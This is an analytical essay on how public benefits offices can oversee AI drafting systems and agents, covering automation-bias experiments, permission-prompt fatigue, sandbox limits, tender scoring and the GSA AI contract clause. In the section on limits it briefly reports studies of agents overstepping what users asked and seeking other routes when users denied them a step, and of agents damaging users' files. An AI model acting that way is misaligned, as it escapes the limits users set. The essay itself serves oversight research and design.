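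Overall accuracy counts every error equally, which a benefits office shouldn't do. Under the office's first requirement, only refusals, reductions and stopped payments wait for an officer's review. If the officer wrongly overturns one, the office pays someone who isn't entitled to the money, but if she rightly overturns one, a tenant keeps their rent support. Review could therefore lower overall accuracy and still protect claimants, at some public expense.

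Nava, which built a chatbot to help caseworkers with benefit rules, describes a randomised trial in which 125 caseworkers answered hypothetical client questions. Those who saw no suggestions got 49% right. The others saw suggestions whose overall accuracy the researchers varied from 53% to 100%. Suggestions that were 96–100% accurate raised caseworkers' accuracy by 27 percentage points, to about 76%, which was still some 20 points below the accuracy of the suggestions themselves.

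In the trial, wrong suggestions cut caseworkers' accuracy by two-thirds on easy questions, the ones they answered best without help. Caseworkers who could have caught the mistakes accepted them instead. The trial measured advice to clients rather than signed decisions that can be appealed, so the size of the effect could differ in a benefits office.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's annotations. They were less likely to correct a wrong annotation when doing so took extra effort. Buyers can easily check whether a product discourages correction in this way, for example by letting users approve a draft with one click but requiring three screens and a written reason to change it.

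Training and background also matter. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an experiment on an identification task, 9.0% of responses from the general public showed automation bias, compared with 3.9% of those from cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The experiment measured only switches from a person's own answer to the AI's wrong one, not failures to notice what the AI left out, such as a dependent child missing from a draft. Those failures may be more common in a benefits office.

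There is still little evidence from ordinary workplaces. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) report a field experiment in college admissions. They describe earlier findings on whether experts correct an algorithm's flaws as mixed and mostly from laboratory or observational studies.

### Supervising an agent

An AI agent gives its supervisor more to check because it takes many steps before it presents a result. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each use a coding agent on six small programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic check in two, and passed the check but contained a hidden defect in the other two. The researchers had warned participants that passing the check didn't guarantee correct code.

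Participants resolved 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%). In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners resolved 17% and advanced programmers 57%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A reviewer who knows housing law may therefore be more useful to an office than one who only knows AI.

Better displays don't seem to solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people checking a web-browsing agent. In an early test, people and the agent together got the price comparison for aquarium passes wrong in ten of twelve attempts. The researchers then built an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident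 that the agent was right. With only 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy. The added confidence is still worrying, since an office might mistake it for good oversight.

In both studies, the supervisors worked in short sessions and knew researchers were watching. People who approve an agent's actions all day may do worse. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 3 of 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them.

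### When a reviewer is worth having

The reviewer needs information that the system lacks. Michigan's judges caught errors because claimants brought them documents. One judge, Nancy Bondar, dismissed a fraud allegation in July 2014 after finding that MiDAS had caused the notice in error. If the caseworker sees only the AI's draft and the extracts it selected, she can check whether the draft is consistent, but she can't tell that a payslip never reached the system. The drafting system should show her the original documents, and she should be free to call the claimant.

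A caseworker also needs time to find defects. In Dissanayake's experiment, people who moved on quickly rarely found anything. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the difference must be time spent fixing the defect once it was found, so doubling a caseworker's time wouldn't necessarily double the number of defects she finds.

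Human overseers need enough authority to stop every decision a fault affects. A caseworker can correct one misread tenancy agreement, but if the system misreads every agreement from one landlord, she needs a way to stop all the resulting refusals and a manager who will act on her report. In Robodebt, reviewers could correct individual cases, but the department kept applying the rule.

Feedback probably helps reviewers catch errors, although the evidence is slight. In the coding study, participants resolved 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they saw how their first solutions had performed. Practice could explain some of the improvement. Their alertness may also have been short-lived. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. A caseworker who learns the result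 of an appeal six months after her decision gets that feedback too late for it to keep her alert in the meantime.

A large number of cases can make human review less reliable. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software workers' permission decisions, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, rather than growing trust. This is another reason for the office to track response times as well as override rates.

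Human review may become less reliable over time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people who stop doing a task lose the skill to judge it, and recommends rotating reviewers and preserving practice. It is a position paper based on older research into automation, and the evidence for AI agents is still early, but its advice is easy to follow. If each caseworker decided one claim in twenty without the AI, caseworkers would keep their skill. The office would also learn how accurate its staff are without help, which it needs to know to tell which side of Vaccaro's split it is on.

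### What limits prevent, and what they cost

Technical limits work even when reviewers are tired, which is their main advantage over human review. A drafting system with no payment tool, for example, can't make a wrong payment. Limits also leave people with less to approve. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that its coding agent Claude Code produces 84% fewer approval prompts when it may act freely inside a sandbox. Reviewers could then give more attention to the actions that matter. However, the figure comes from the vendor and measures prompts rather than accidents, and the protection depends on someone configuring the sandbox correctly.

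Narrower permissions can also be more convenient for users. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a tool that offered lasting permissions with boundaries, such as access to one project folder. Participants granted lasting permission 3.5 times as often as with the ordinary prompt and answered fewer prompts. They also gave away less access, since each grant had a boundary, while the ordinary "Always Allow" gave unrestricted use of the tool.

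Limits on data or tools do little when a system does its permitted job badly. MiDAS judged unemployment claims and Robodebt compared income records, as their owners intended, so tighter restrictions wouldn't have corrected either one. A limit on volume might have contained the damage. For example, Michigan could have let MiDAS make 200 fraud findings, then required staff to check a sample before it made the next 200. If the error rate was anywhere near those the state later found, staff would have found enough errors in the first sample to end the scheme.

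Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described AI agents that did more than they had asked while staying within their permissions. For example, restricting the drafting system to one claimant's records won't stop it from rewriting a decision letter that the caseworker has already corrected. Agents also tend to look for another way to do a task when a user denies them one.

Limits can also make a system less useful or even less accurate. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes, citing earlier research, that permissions set in advance may not fit a later situation. Suppose a claimant has moved from another district, and the AI can't open her old rent records because they are under a different reference number. It drafts a refusal for lack of rent history. The caseworker then has to find the records herself, and if she doesn't, the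 limit has harmed the claimant it was meant to protect. The office can measure this effect by running the same test claims with wider and narrower access.

Staff may work around an awkward tool. A caseworker who finds the approved system too restrictive could paste a claimant's letter into a public chatbot, where none of the office's limits apply. It is hard to say how often this happens. The closest evidence concerns people who remove protections from the tools they already have. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. User review played a part in 105 of them, and in 80 the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. Reports of damage can't show how many people turned on automatic approval without harm.

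Experienced users of Claude Code enable automatic approval more often than beginners, but they also interrupt the agent more often, according to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). They seem to watch for trouble instead of approving each step, so turning off prompts isn't always careless. A benefits office can stop its staff from changing the settings on an approved tool, but it can't control the chatbot on a caseworker's phone, so its best protection is probably an approved tool that staff find tolerable.

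### When the unsupervised system is safer

Suppose the deciding system wrongly refuses 1% of 10,000 claims a year, and the drafting system with its caseworkers wrongly refuses 3%. Choosing the supervised system would deny 200 more people a year the housing support they were owed, and a person's signature on the letter would not reduce the harm to them. Supporters of the deciding system could fairly say the office had paid extra for the appearance of safety.

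Review also causes delays, which harm people who need money now. By December 2022, after the pandemic surge in claims, Michigan had about 800,000 open fraud investigations and had made no payments in nearly 80% of them, Michigan Capitol Confidential reports. Some of those claims were surely fraudulent, but any honest claimants were waiting too. A fair comparison of systems has to count the delay each one adds as well as its errors.

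Green accepts much of this. Where an algorithm is trustworthy and a decision needs little discretion, he would let it decide mainly or entirely alone, and he warns that too much human involvement could make the decisions worse. Checking whether a tenant's income is below a fixed limit needs little discretion, but deciding whether two people who share a flat are living as a couple requires interpreting the rules, and the facts may be in dispute. An algorithm's high accuracy on past decisions about couples wouldn't settle that question if those decisions were themselves doubtful.

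The error rates must also include rare, large failures, such as a misread tax file. If such a fault made the deciding system send 2,000 wrong refusals once every five years, its yearly average would rise from 100 to 500, and the drafting system, with 300, would be safer. If a manager could stop the deciding system after 200 letters, its average would be only 140, and it would again be clearly safer.

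For simple claims, the office may get more safety from a stop control, a cap on daily refusals and regular checks on a sample of decisions than from having a caseworker approve every decision. If the software makes fewer harmful errors on those claims, even counting its rare failures, a tender that requires a caseworker's approval for each one makes the service less safe. The office could still send household disputes to caseworkers and let the software handle the income checks. Vaccaro and her co-authors think dividing work in advance is promising, but only three of the 106 experiments they reviewed tested it, and the average gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

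## How a tender weighs oversight against performance and price

An office that knows how much human review its claims need must still decide how oversight will count in picking a winner. It can make oversight a mandatory requirement or score it as an award criterion. The choice affects both what vendors put into their bids and which bid wins.

### A minimum or a score

Suppose the benefits office rejects any system that can issue a refusal without an officer's approval, then awards the contract on price. A vendor whose product has an approval step gains nothing by improving it. Showing the officer the claimant's original payslip next to the draft, for example, would cost money to build and earn no credit. Asker and Cantillon (2008), in *Properties of scoring auctions*, prove more generally that if a buyer sets minimum standards and then compares only prices, every supplier offers exactly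 the minimum. The same logic applies when a tender scores price and performance but not oversight.

The proof assumes that suppliers can adjust quality and that better quality costs more. A vendor that sells one product to all its customers, though, may not bother to remove a good evidence screen for one tender. The office could then, by luck, get more than it asked for.

Scoring oversight gives vendors a reason to exceed the minimum, but it also lets them offset weak oversight with better performance or a lower price. The office should therefore make anything it is unwilling to trade away a mandatory requirement, such as an officer's approval of refusals and a working stop control. Points suit matters of degree, such as how clearly the screen shows the evidence. The Diputació de Barcelona, a provincial council, includes human oversight among the mandatory requirements in its model clause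 for lower-risk AI, and the buyer asks for more oversight where the risk is higher.

A buyer can also set a minimum for part of the score. In one tender by the Junta de Andalucía, the regional government of Andalusia, bids needed at least 25 of the 49 points that evaluators awarded by judgement. The three bids got 38.13, 30.05 and 29.40, so the minimum excluded none of them. It applied to the total across all the judged criteria, so a bid could do badly on one and still pass. A minimum meant to protect oversight has to apply to the oversight points alone.

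### Two invented bids

In this invented example, two vendors compete for the housing-support contract, and both meet the mandatory requirements. Bid A's system is faster, more accurate and cheaper, but it shows officers only its own summary of each claim. Bid B's system shows them the original documents and lets them pause a whole batch. The office gives performance 50% of the weight, price 40% and oversight 10%.

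| | Performance | Price | Oversight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bid A | 95 | 90 | 30 | 86.5 |
| Bid B | 85 | 75 | 90 | 81.5 |

Bid A wins by five points. At these weights, one point for performance counts as much as five for oversight, so A's ten-point lead in performance nearly offsets B's sixty-point lead in oversight. A's lower price more than makes up the difference.

If performance and price keep their 5:4 ratio, A averages 92.8 on the two together and B 80.6, a gap of 12.2. With an oversight weight of *w*, B wins when

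60*w* > 12.2 × (1 − *w*),

which happens once *w* exceeds about 17%. An office that thinks of 10% as a serious commitment to oversight would still buy the system with the weaker controls. That could be the right choice if A's better performance means fewer tenants wrongly lose their support. But the office should try its draft weights on made-up bids like these before it publishes them.

Bidder A can also raise its oversight score without changing its product. Suppose its sales team rewrites the answer on oversight and the evaluators raise the score from 30 to 75. B's lead on oversight shrinks to 15 points, and oversight now needs a weight of about 45% for B to win. It would then count for nearly as much as performance and price combined, and the office would mostly be rewarding well-written answers. A floor of 50 points wouldn't exclude A, because the rewritten answer scores above it. The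 office can avoid this only by basing the score on tests with its own cases.

### The theory of scoring auctions

Economists call a tender that ranks bids by a published formula a scoring auction. Yeon-Koo Che analysed such auctions in 1993, and Asker and Cantillon extended the theory to suppliers that differ in several ways, as when one vendor writes cheap software and another adds review features cheaply. In their model, the buyer ranks each bid by

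score = *φ*(*Q*) − *p*,

where *Q* is the quality on offer, *φ*(*Q*) is the money the buyer credits for it and *p* is the price. A vendor that needs a score of *t* to win can charge *φ*(*Q*) − *t*. If the work costs *c*(*Q*), its profit is

*φ*(*Q*) − *c*(*Q*) − *t*.

A vendor's rivals affect the score it needs to win, but not which level of quality earns it the most profit. The vendor therefore adds a feature whenever the buyer credits more for it than it costs to build. If the office credits £40,000 for showing original documents, a vendor that can do this for £25,000 will include it, while one that would have to spend £60,000 will leave it out.

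This is why a score that matches the buyer's real preferences does better in the model than a minimum with a price-only award. Under the score, bidders who can supply quality cheaply offer more of it, whereas the minimum holds every bidder to the same level. Asker and Cantillon (2010) later found that scoring auctions also do better for the buyer than bargaining, even though bargaining leaves more room to adapt the design.

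Che found that, under some conditions, a buyer does best by crediting quality at less than its true value. A vendor that is unusually good at quality would otherwise keep much of its advantage as profit, and the lower credit makes it compete harder on price. An office could cite this result to defend a 10% weight for oversight, but only if it had first worked out what oversight was worth. The result also covers only the buyer's own gain, so it leaves out a tenant's losses unless the office counted them when valuing oversight.

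Many US states rank bids for large road projects by cost plus the number of days the work will take, with each day priced at the value of the time road users lose. Asker and Cantillon report that 38 states used this method by 2003. The benefits office could similarly price each bid's review time per claim at an officer's hourly cost. But while days of roadworks are easy to verify, a short review could mean either that the screen is clear or that the officer isn't reading it. The office would have to measure review time in a test that also requires officers to catch a set share of planted errors.

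Some of the theory's assumptions fit AI purchases badly. Asker and Cantillon assume that each vendor's costs are independent of its rivals' costs, but several bidders may build on the same developer's model and face the same price rise. They also assume that each extra pound in price lowers a bid's score by the same amount. Some public buyers instead score price by dividing the lowest price by each bid's price, so the penalty depends on rivals' prices.

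Suppose a third vendor bids £270,000 a year, A bids £300,000 and B bids £360,000. That formula gives A 90 points and B 75, as in the example. If the third vendor withdraws, A has the lowest price and gets 100, while B rises only to 83. At an oversight weight of 17.5%, the withdrawal changes the winner from B to A, though neither has changed its offer.

The most important assumption is that a contract can specify quality and the buyer can enforce it. Asker and Cantillon say all their results depend on it. It is hard to specify in a contract that officers will catch mistakes in the eleventh month, and a different theory deals with that problem.

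### Paying for what is easy to measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines people who have several tasks, only some of which their payer can measure. In its opening example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may drill basic skills and neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking. A vendor that the benefits office pays for each closed claim has a similar reason to work on speed and neglect the screens that help officers find mistakes.

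With one measured task and one unmeasured task, the best reward for the measured task starts from

*B*₁ − *B*₂ × (*C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂).

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values to the payer of an extra hour on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. The fraction is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra measured hour displaces. Noise in the measurement lowers the reward further if the vendor dislikes risk. If an hour of work on speed is worth £100 to the office, an hour on the review screen is worth £150, and each hour on speed takes half an hour from the screen, the office should reward speed at only £25 an hour. If each hour on speed takes a full hour from the screen, the figure is negative, so a bonus for speed does more harm than good.

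Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a builder whose client can measure how late the work is but not how carefully it is done. If the job is worthless without that care, the best contract in their model pays a flat fee with no bonus for finishing on time. The flat fee works because the builder will do some good work without a bonus. By the same reasoning, the benefits office might pay a flat annual fee instead of a fee per claim.

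Restrictions can replace rewards where performance is hard to assess, which is a good argument for bounded systems. For example, an office that can't tell how well its officers would check payments can buy a system with no payment tool.

The theory works fairly well for a system integrator with a small team on the office's project, because that team has limited hours to divide after the contract starts. It works less well for a large software company, which built its product for thousands of customers before the tender and won't reassign engineers just because one office pays per claim. Speed and oversight can also improve together, as when better records make faults quicker to fix and decisions easier to reconstruct. Under the formula, the reward for the measured task should then be stronger.

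The evidence Holmstrom and Milgrom cite comes from sales forces and fast-food chains, so it is only suggestive for software. An office can also measure oversight by planting errors in test claims and counting how many its officers catch.

### What a cheap bid leaves out

The office pays for more than the vendor's product. It also pays officers to review drafts, correct wrong decisions and defend appeals, and it will eventually have to pay to move its records to another system. If the price score ignores those costs, a vendor can lower its bid by leaving more work to the buyer.

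The table below adds the missing costs to bids A and B. All the figures are invented and are based on a five-year contract with 3,000 proposed refusals a year that need an officer's review. A's drafts are more accurate, but officers who see only a summary miss more of the mistakes that remain.

| Cost per year | Bid A | Bid B |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's price | £300,000 | £360,000 |
| Officers' review time, at £30 an hour (A: 20 minutes each; B: 12) | £30,000 | £18,000 |
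| Correcting wrong refusals, at £500 each (A: 150; B: 60) | £75,000 | £30,000 |
| Appeals against half of those refusals, at £400 each | £30,000 | £12,000 |
| Exit, spread over five years (A: £150,000; B: £25,000) | £30,000 | £5,000 |
| **Total** | **£465,000** | **£425,000** |

B costs £60,000 a year more to buy but £40,000 less in total. If the office scored total cost and no other bid was lower, B would get 100 points for cost and A would get 91. B would then win 91.5 to 87.1, with oversight still weighted at 10%.

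This scoring counts some of B's advantage twice, because catching errors both lowers B's costs and earns it oversight points. Without those points, A would win by 84.1 to 82.5. The office should give oversight points for benefits the cost table leaves out, such as how quickly a manager can halt a rare, large failure.

The comparison also depends heavily on the number of errors. Each wrong refusal costs the office an average of £700 in this example. If officers using A let through fewer than about 93 wrong refusals a year, instead of 150, A would be cheaper overall. A highly automated bid may well deserve to win, but the office has to get the error figure from tests with its own officers, not from the vendor's accuracy rate.

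Exit costs are easy to overlook because they come years after the award. OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* lists vendor lock-in among the risks of AI tools for procurement offices. The Open Contracting Partnership advises buyers to plan for maintenance, updates and version control. Officers also need time to retest each new version, and the total cost should include that time.

A budget table won't include every harm. The £500 covers the office's work in correcting a refusal, but not the far greater harm to a tenant who has lost her home in the meantime. The office can estimate such harm separately or use mandatory requirements to guard against it.

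### Weights in published tenders

It is hard to find a published AI tender that discloses a weight for oversight, governance or safety. One comes from the Organization of Ibero-American States (OEI, 2026), which sought a system to sort complaints to Chile's education regulator. The AI suggests each complaint's topic and urgency and whether it falls within the regulator's remit, and officials make the final decision.

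Technical criteria make up 75% of the score, price 20% and complete paperwork 5%. "Responsible AI" is 10% of a criterion that is 20% of the technical score, so it is worth 1.5 points out of 100. A bidder earns the full 1.5 points by describing a concrete method for reducing bias and explaining the system's conclusions, and half of that by making general remarks. A bidder that ignores the subject loses as many points as one whose price is 8% above the lowest. A bidder that can document four past projects in AI language processing instead of five loses 11.25 points.

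Sixty of the 100 points depend on how many past projects the firm and its staff have done, perhaps because invoices and contracts are easy to check. Holmstrom and Milgrom worried that workers would neglect whatever nobody measures, and the officials who write scoring rules may do the same.

However, the tender supports oversight through more than the 1.5 points. It requires a monitoring dashboard that shows how often officials accept the AI's suggestion unchanged and lets supervisors study the cases where officials disagreed with it. Bidders can also earn 7.5 points for having built dashboards or similar displays before. OEI therefore ensures that the regulator gets a tool for supervising the AI, but gives bidders little reason to offer a better one. The price score counts only what the vendor charges, not the officials' time.

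Chile also had standard bidding terms for AI projects from 2022. The OECD reports that they included requirements for transparency, privacy, non-discrimination and explainability. According to Universidad de los Andes' *Administrative Basis for the Procurement of Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Projects*, the terms were mandatory for state bodies but are no longer in force.

The Washington, DC, government's *AI Procurement Handbook* gives agencies a tender template that allows up to 75 points for technical quality and 25 for price. "System Management and Oversight" is one of three technical factors, and each agency decides how many points it gets. An even split among the three would give it 25. But the factor also covers accuracy, bias and reliability, and only one of its five parts is about whether a person can overwrite the AI's output. If the five parts were also weighted equally,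 that one would be worth five points.

The template includes a contract clause requiring that a human evaluator be able to overrule any output. For the scored factors, the DC government gives three marks out of five to a bid that just meets the requirements and five only to one that exceeds most of them, so vendors have some reason to go beyond the minimum.

Denver's 2025 search for a pool of AI vendors appears to have put less emphasis on oversight. *Denver issues RFP for AI city solutions* (Andrews, 2025) lists the assessment criteria as technical capability, security compliance, scalability and cost efficiency, though the city's detailed requirements may still have included oversight. There are too few examples to tell how much weight public buyers usually give oversight.

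### Objections to scoring oversight

Extra criteria can drive bidders away, since a small vendor may not be able to afford the required evidence. In Asker and Cantillon's model, the buyer's expected gain equals the most that the second-best bidder could have offered, because the winner has to beat that bidder. If the second-best bidder stays away, the buyer gets a worse deal even though the winner is the same. A scored criterion, unlike a mandatory one, at least doesn't exclude anyone. The buyer can also keep costs down by asking every bidder for short written answers and testing only the leading two or three products, provided it announces this in advance.

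A detailed requirement can also block better designs. If the office insists on an officer's approval for every decision, it can't let software handle simple income checks alone, even where that would be safer. Scoring results avoids most of this problem. The office can award points for the share of planted errors caught, or for the seconds needed to halt a batch, and let vendors choose their own method. This requires a proper test, which takes time for both the office and the vendors.

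Evaluators may disagree about what good oversight looks like. The Basque Government recommends objective wording for quality criteria, and the Georgia Technology Authority's *GS-25-002 Procurement of AI Tools Guidelines for Responsible Use* calls for a standard scoring rubric for AI-related risks, benefits and compliance. Such rules help, but evaluators still have to use judgement. OEI's evaluators, for example, use a simple scale of 0, 50 and 100, but must decide whether a bidder's method is concrete enough for full marks. A timed test of a stop control leaves much less room for disagreement.

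Clear measurements also help the office if a losing bidder goes to court. The Open Contracting Partnership advises buyers to keep detailed records of their criteria, scores and decisions. But even a failed challenge can delay the contract. If the office can't run tests before the award and has only the vendors' written answers, it should keep the weight for oversight small and rely on mandatory requirements that it can test before it accepts the system.

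## The oversight duty in United States federal contracts

A clause in a central buyer's framework contracts applies to every order that agencies place under them, whereas an award criterion affects one purchase. In 2026 the US General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates such contracts for federal agencies, wrote an AI clause, numbered 552.239-7001, that includes a duty to support human oversight. The clause went through three versions in under seven months, during which the oversight duty became weaker.

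GSA published the first draft on 6 March and gave contractors two weeks to comment, according to Mondaq's *AI For GSA Contractors* (2026). It published a second draft on 17 June in a Federal Register notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), with comments due by 3 August. GSA issued the final version on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October.

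The final version is a "class deviation", a change to GSA's purchasing rules that applies before any formal rulemaking. Contracting officers may use a deviation's text at once and must use it from its effective date, according to GSA's senior procurement executive in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026). A deviation lasts until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulation. Officers can also add it to an existing contract, but only with "appropriate consideration", meaning the contractor gets something in return. GSA says formal rulemaking with public comment will follow, so the wording could change again. The dates are unknown, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

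### What happened to the oversight paragraph

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required contractors to give the government a means of human oversight, intervention and traceability. It also set detailed duties for systems that reason in steps, retrieve documents or act as agents. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, quotes and describes the final version of the oversight paragraph, which is looser.

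| | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight and intervention | "a means" | "commercially reasonable means", for the contracted use case |
| Steps to summarise | Intermediate actions and decision points | The steps that the system records |
| Choice of AI model | Each routing decision (which model handled a request), with the reason | No separate duty reported |
| Sources | Complete attribution, with direct links and relevant excerpts | No separate duty reported |
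| Where officials find this | The output, an audit trail and, where applicable, the user interface | The user interface if there is one, a documented programming interface (API), and an audit trail available through it |

Suppose the benefits office is a federal agency that orders the drafting system through GSA. The duty on sources would have helped its caseworkers most, because links and excerpts would have let them check a draft against the original documents. Without that duty, the office has to ask for the links itself.

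Losing the reasons for routing decisions matters less. A caseworker has little use for an explanation of why the software chose one model over another, and, as Green warned, explanations can make people trust wrong outputs. For the same reason, GSA probably did not harm overseers by specifying that the summary covers recorded steps and not the model's internal reasoning. For example, a record showing that the system opened the wrong tenant's file is more useful than a fluent explanation of why it recommended a refusal.

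The phrase "the steps that the system records" lets the vendor decide much of what is recorded. A reviewer can use the summary to reconstruct a bad decision if the drafting system records every file it opens and every search it runs, but a summary of only the time and the finished draft would be nearly useless, even if accurate. The office should specify in its order which steps the system must record.

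"Commercially reasonable" is also open to argument. A vendor will probably read it as whatever comparable products offer at a normal price. That may be enough to secure a stop control, since most of the agents that Staufer and colleagues reviewed have a documented one. A vendor could more easily resist a less common request, such as a way to pause one batch of letters while the rest go out. The phrase "for the contracted use case" helps the office, because controls that would be excessive for a tool that summarises meetings may be reasonable for one that drafts refusals of housing support, provided the office has described that use in the contract.

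GSA also changed who owns the logs. In the March draft, logs and metadata were among the "Data Outputs" that the government owned and could export in an open format. The final clause excludes them from that definition, according to a comparison of the June and final versions published by Mondaq (2026). The office can still access the logs through the audit trail while the contract runs. But if a claimant's appeal is heard after the office has changed vendors, the records that explain the refusal may have stayed with the old vendor. An office that expects appeals should require a copy of the logs when the contract ends.

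### The contractors' objection

Many companies that sell AI to the government don't make the underlying model. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of firms that sell to the government, objected to the June draft on behalf of such companies in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). It argued that a system integrator can't compel a model developer to disclose the intermediate steps that the draft required.

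GSA's March draft made the contractor responsible for the compliance of every "Service Provider", meaning any entity that provided, operated or licensed the AI without being party to the contract. The June draft instead defined four roles in the supply chain (developer, operator, integrator and service provider), with a companion clause for each. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, pointed out that these duties would apply to companies that might not be party to the main contract.

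An integrator may be one of a developer's many customers, all on the same standard terms. If the developer refuses to disclose something, the integrator can either sign the government contract and risk breaching it or decline to bid. If enough integrators decline, agencies get fewer bids and perhaps worse products, without any protection from the oversight duty.

This is persuasive for some steps but not for others. The integrator's software fetches a rent record, sends it to the model and files the draft, so the integrator can log those steps without the developer's help. But the integrator can't see whether the developer's service passed the request to a smaller model, or why. Some integrators might therefore have been unable to meet the March duty to explain routing decisions, but most could have met the duty to show which documents the system used. GSA could have dropped the routing duty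 and kept the one on documents.

In the final clause, GSA also narrowed the flow-down, so contractors now pass duties only to subcontractors that handle government data while designing, developing, deploying or operating the system. FedScoop reports that the contractor must use "best efforts" to vet those subcontractors. The contractor can use the subcontractors' attestations and existing audit or certification material as evidence of those efforts, according to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026).

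If an integrator sends claims to the developer's servers, the developer handles government data and the duties can extend to it. They don't extend to the developer if the integrator runs an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on its own machines. This limit is sensible because the integrator then controls the version and can keep its own logs. The difficult case is a hosted model whose developer won't accept the duties. Legal 500 notes that the contractor may remain responsible even though it doesn't control the model and depends on the developer to learn of changes and incidents.

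### Whose comments changed the text

FedScoop reports that GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. Some of the final text matches what commenters wanted. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews wrote that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the flow-down now depends on who handles government data. At a July listening session, Jessica Tillipman proposed a test for protecting information about how the government uses AI, and the final clause contains a similar definition.

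A resemblance between a comment and a later change doesn't prove that the comment caused the change. According to the law firm alert *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026), GSA said that the June draft responded to comments on the first draft. In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’*, a GSA spokesperson says the final clause reflects engagement with stakeholders throughout the rulemaking process, and that GSA is using their feedback to clarify duties and improve "commercial workability". The spokesperson doesn't link any comment to a particular edit, and GSA doesn't expect to publish a line-by-line comparison.

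The limit to recorded steps answers part of the Coalition's complaint, but there is no direct evidence that the complaint led to it, and the dates add some doubt. ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026) reports that GSA's memo gives July as the date it approved the section. The Coalition did not file its comments until 3 August. The July date may refer to an earlier text of the section.

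Industry didn't get everything it asked for. The Professional Services Council (PSC 2026) wanted a phased start and relief from "unworkable" flow-down duties for developers of open-weight models, and Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule. GSA made the clause mandatory for new solicitations three weeks after issuing it. It exempted fully open models from the flow-down of rules on foreign control, but not models with only their weights published.

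In a joint letter, four civil-society groups (the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Upturn) raised the draft's "unbiased AI" rules as a key concern. After the final version came out, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology praised its data protections and the right to suspend a system. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation worried that officials could still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". No one quoted in the FedScoop article mentions the weaker oversight paragraph. Contractors had a commercial reason to fight over that paragraph's details, and it isn't clear that anyone pushed as hard for stronger oversight.

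### Notice, testing, suspension and incidents

An overseer needs to know when the system changes. Under the final clause, the contractor has seven calendar days to report a material change that materially weakens safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, increases bias, or makes outputs less accurate. In the March draft, the seven days began when the contractor identified the change, so the notice could arrive after the change took effect. An office that decides 400 claims a day could process 2,000 claims with a weakened system in one working week before it was notified.

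Buyers get earlier warning of larger changes. Legal 500 lists 30 days' written notice before a contractor adds or replaces a model, and a deadline of five business days for passing on a developer's announcement that it is retiring one. The benefits office could use the 30 days to repeat its tests with planted errors, but notice alone would not let it refuse the change. It would have to negotiate separately for its own draft requirement that the approved version keep running until the office accepts a new one. An integrator may be unable to agree to that if the developer is about to switch off the old model.

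The government may also test the system. The March draft let it run automated assessments at any time on the system "as deployed and configured for government users", and required the contractor to supply the tools. The government didn't have to share its test questions. The final clause keeps a right to run automated assessments, which may cover safety, bias, truthfulness and other factors the government chooses.

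These automated tests can measure how often the AI drafts a wrong refusal, but not how often a caseworker catches it, because no caseworker takes part. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together often do worse than the better of the two alone, so the benefits office could get excellent benchmark results and still have poor oversight. To find out how well its caseworkers catch errors, the office would need to run trials with its own staff.

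GSA strengthened the government's right to suspend use. The June draft allowed suspension "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed", which could lead to disputes over whether an issue existed and whether the vendor had fixed it. The final clause allows suspension "at any time". If a manager saw 2,000 refusals in one morning, her office could suspend use without first diagnosing the fault. She would still need a control that halts the letters within minutes, and staff who can take over the claims.

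Ending a contract is slower and may cost the agency money. The June draft required written notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). In the final clause, GSA caps the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs after such a termination at 25% of the affected order. On a one-year order worth $300,000, the cap would be $75,000. If shutting down the system cost $150,000, the agency would pay at least half, even though the contractor was at fault. This gives an agency some reason to tolerate a contractor whose oversight controls don't work properly.

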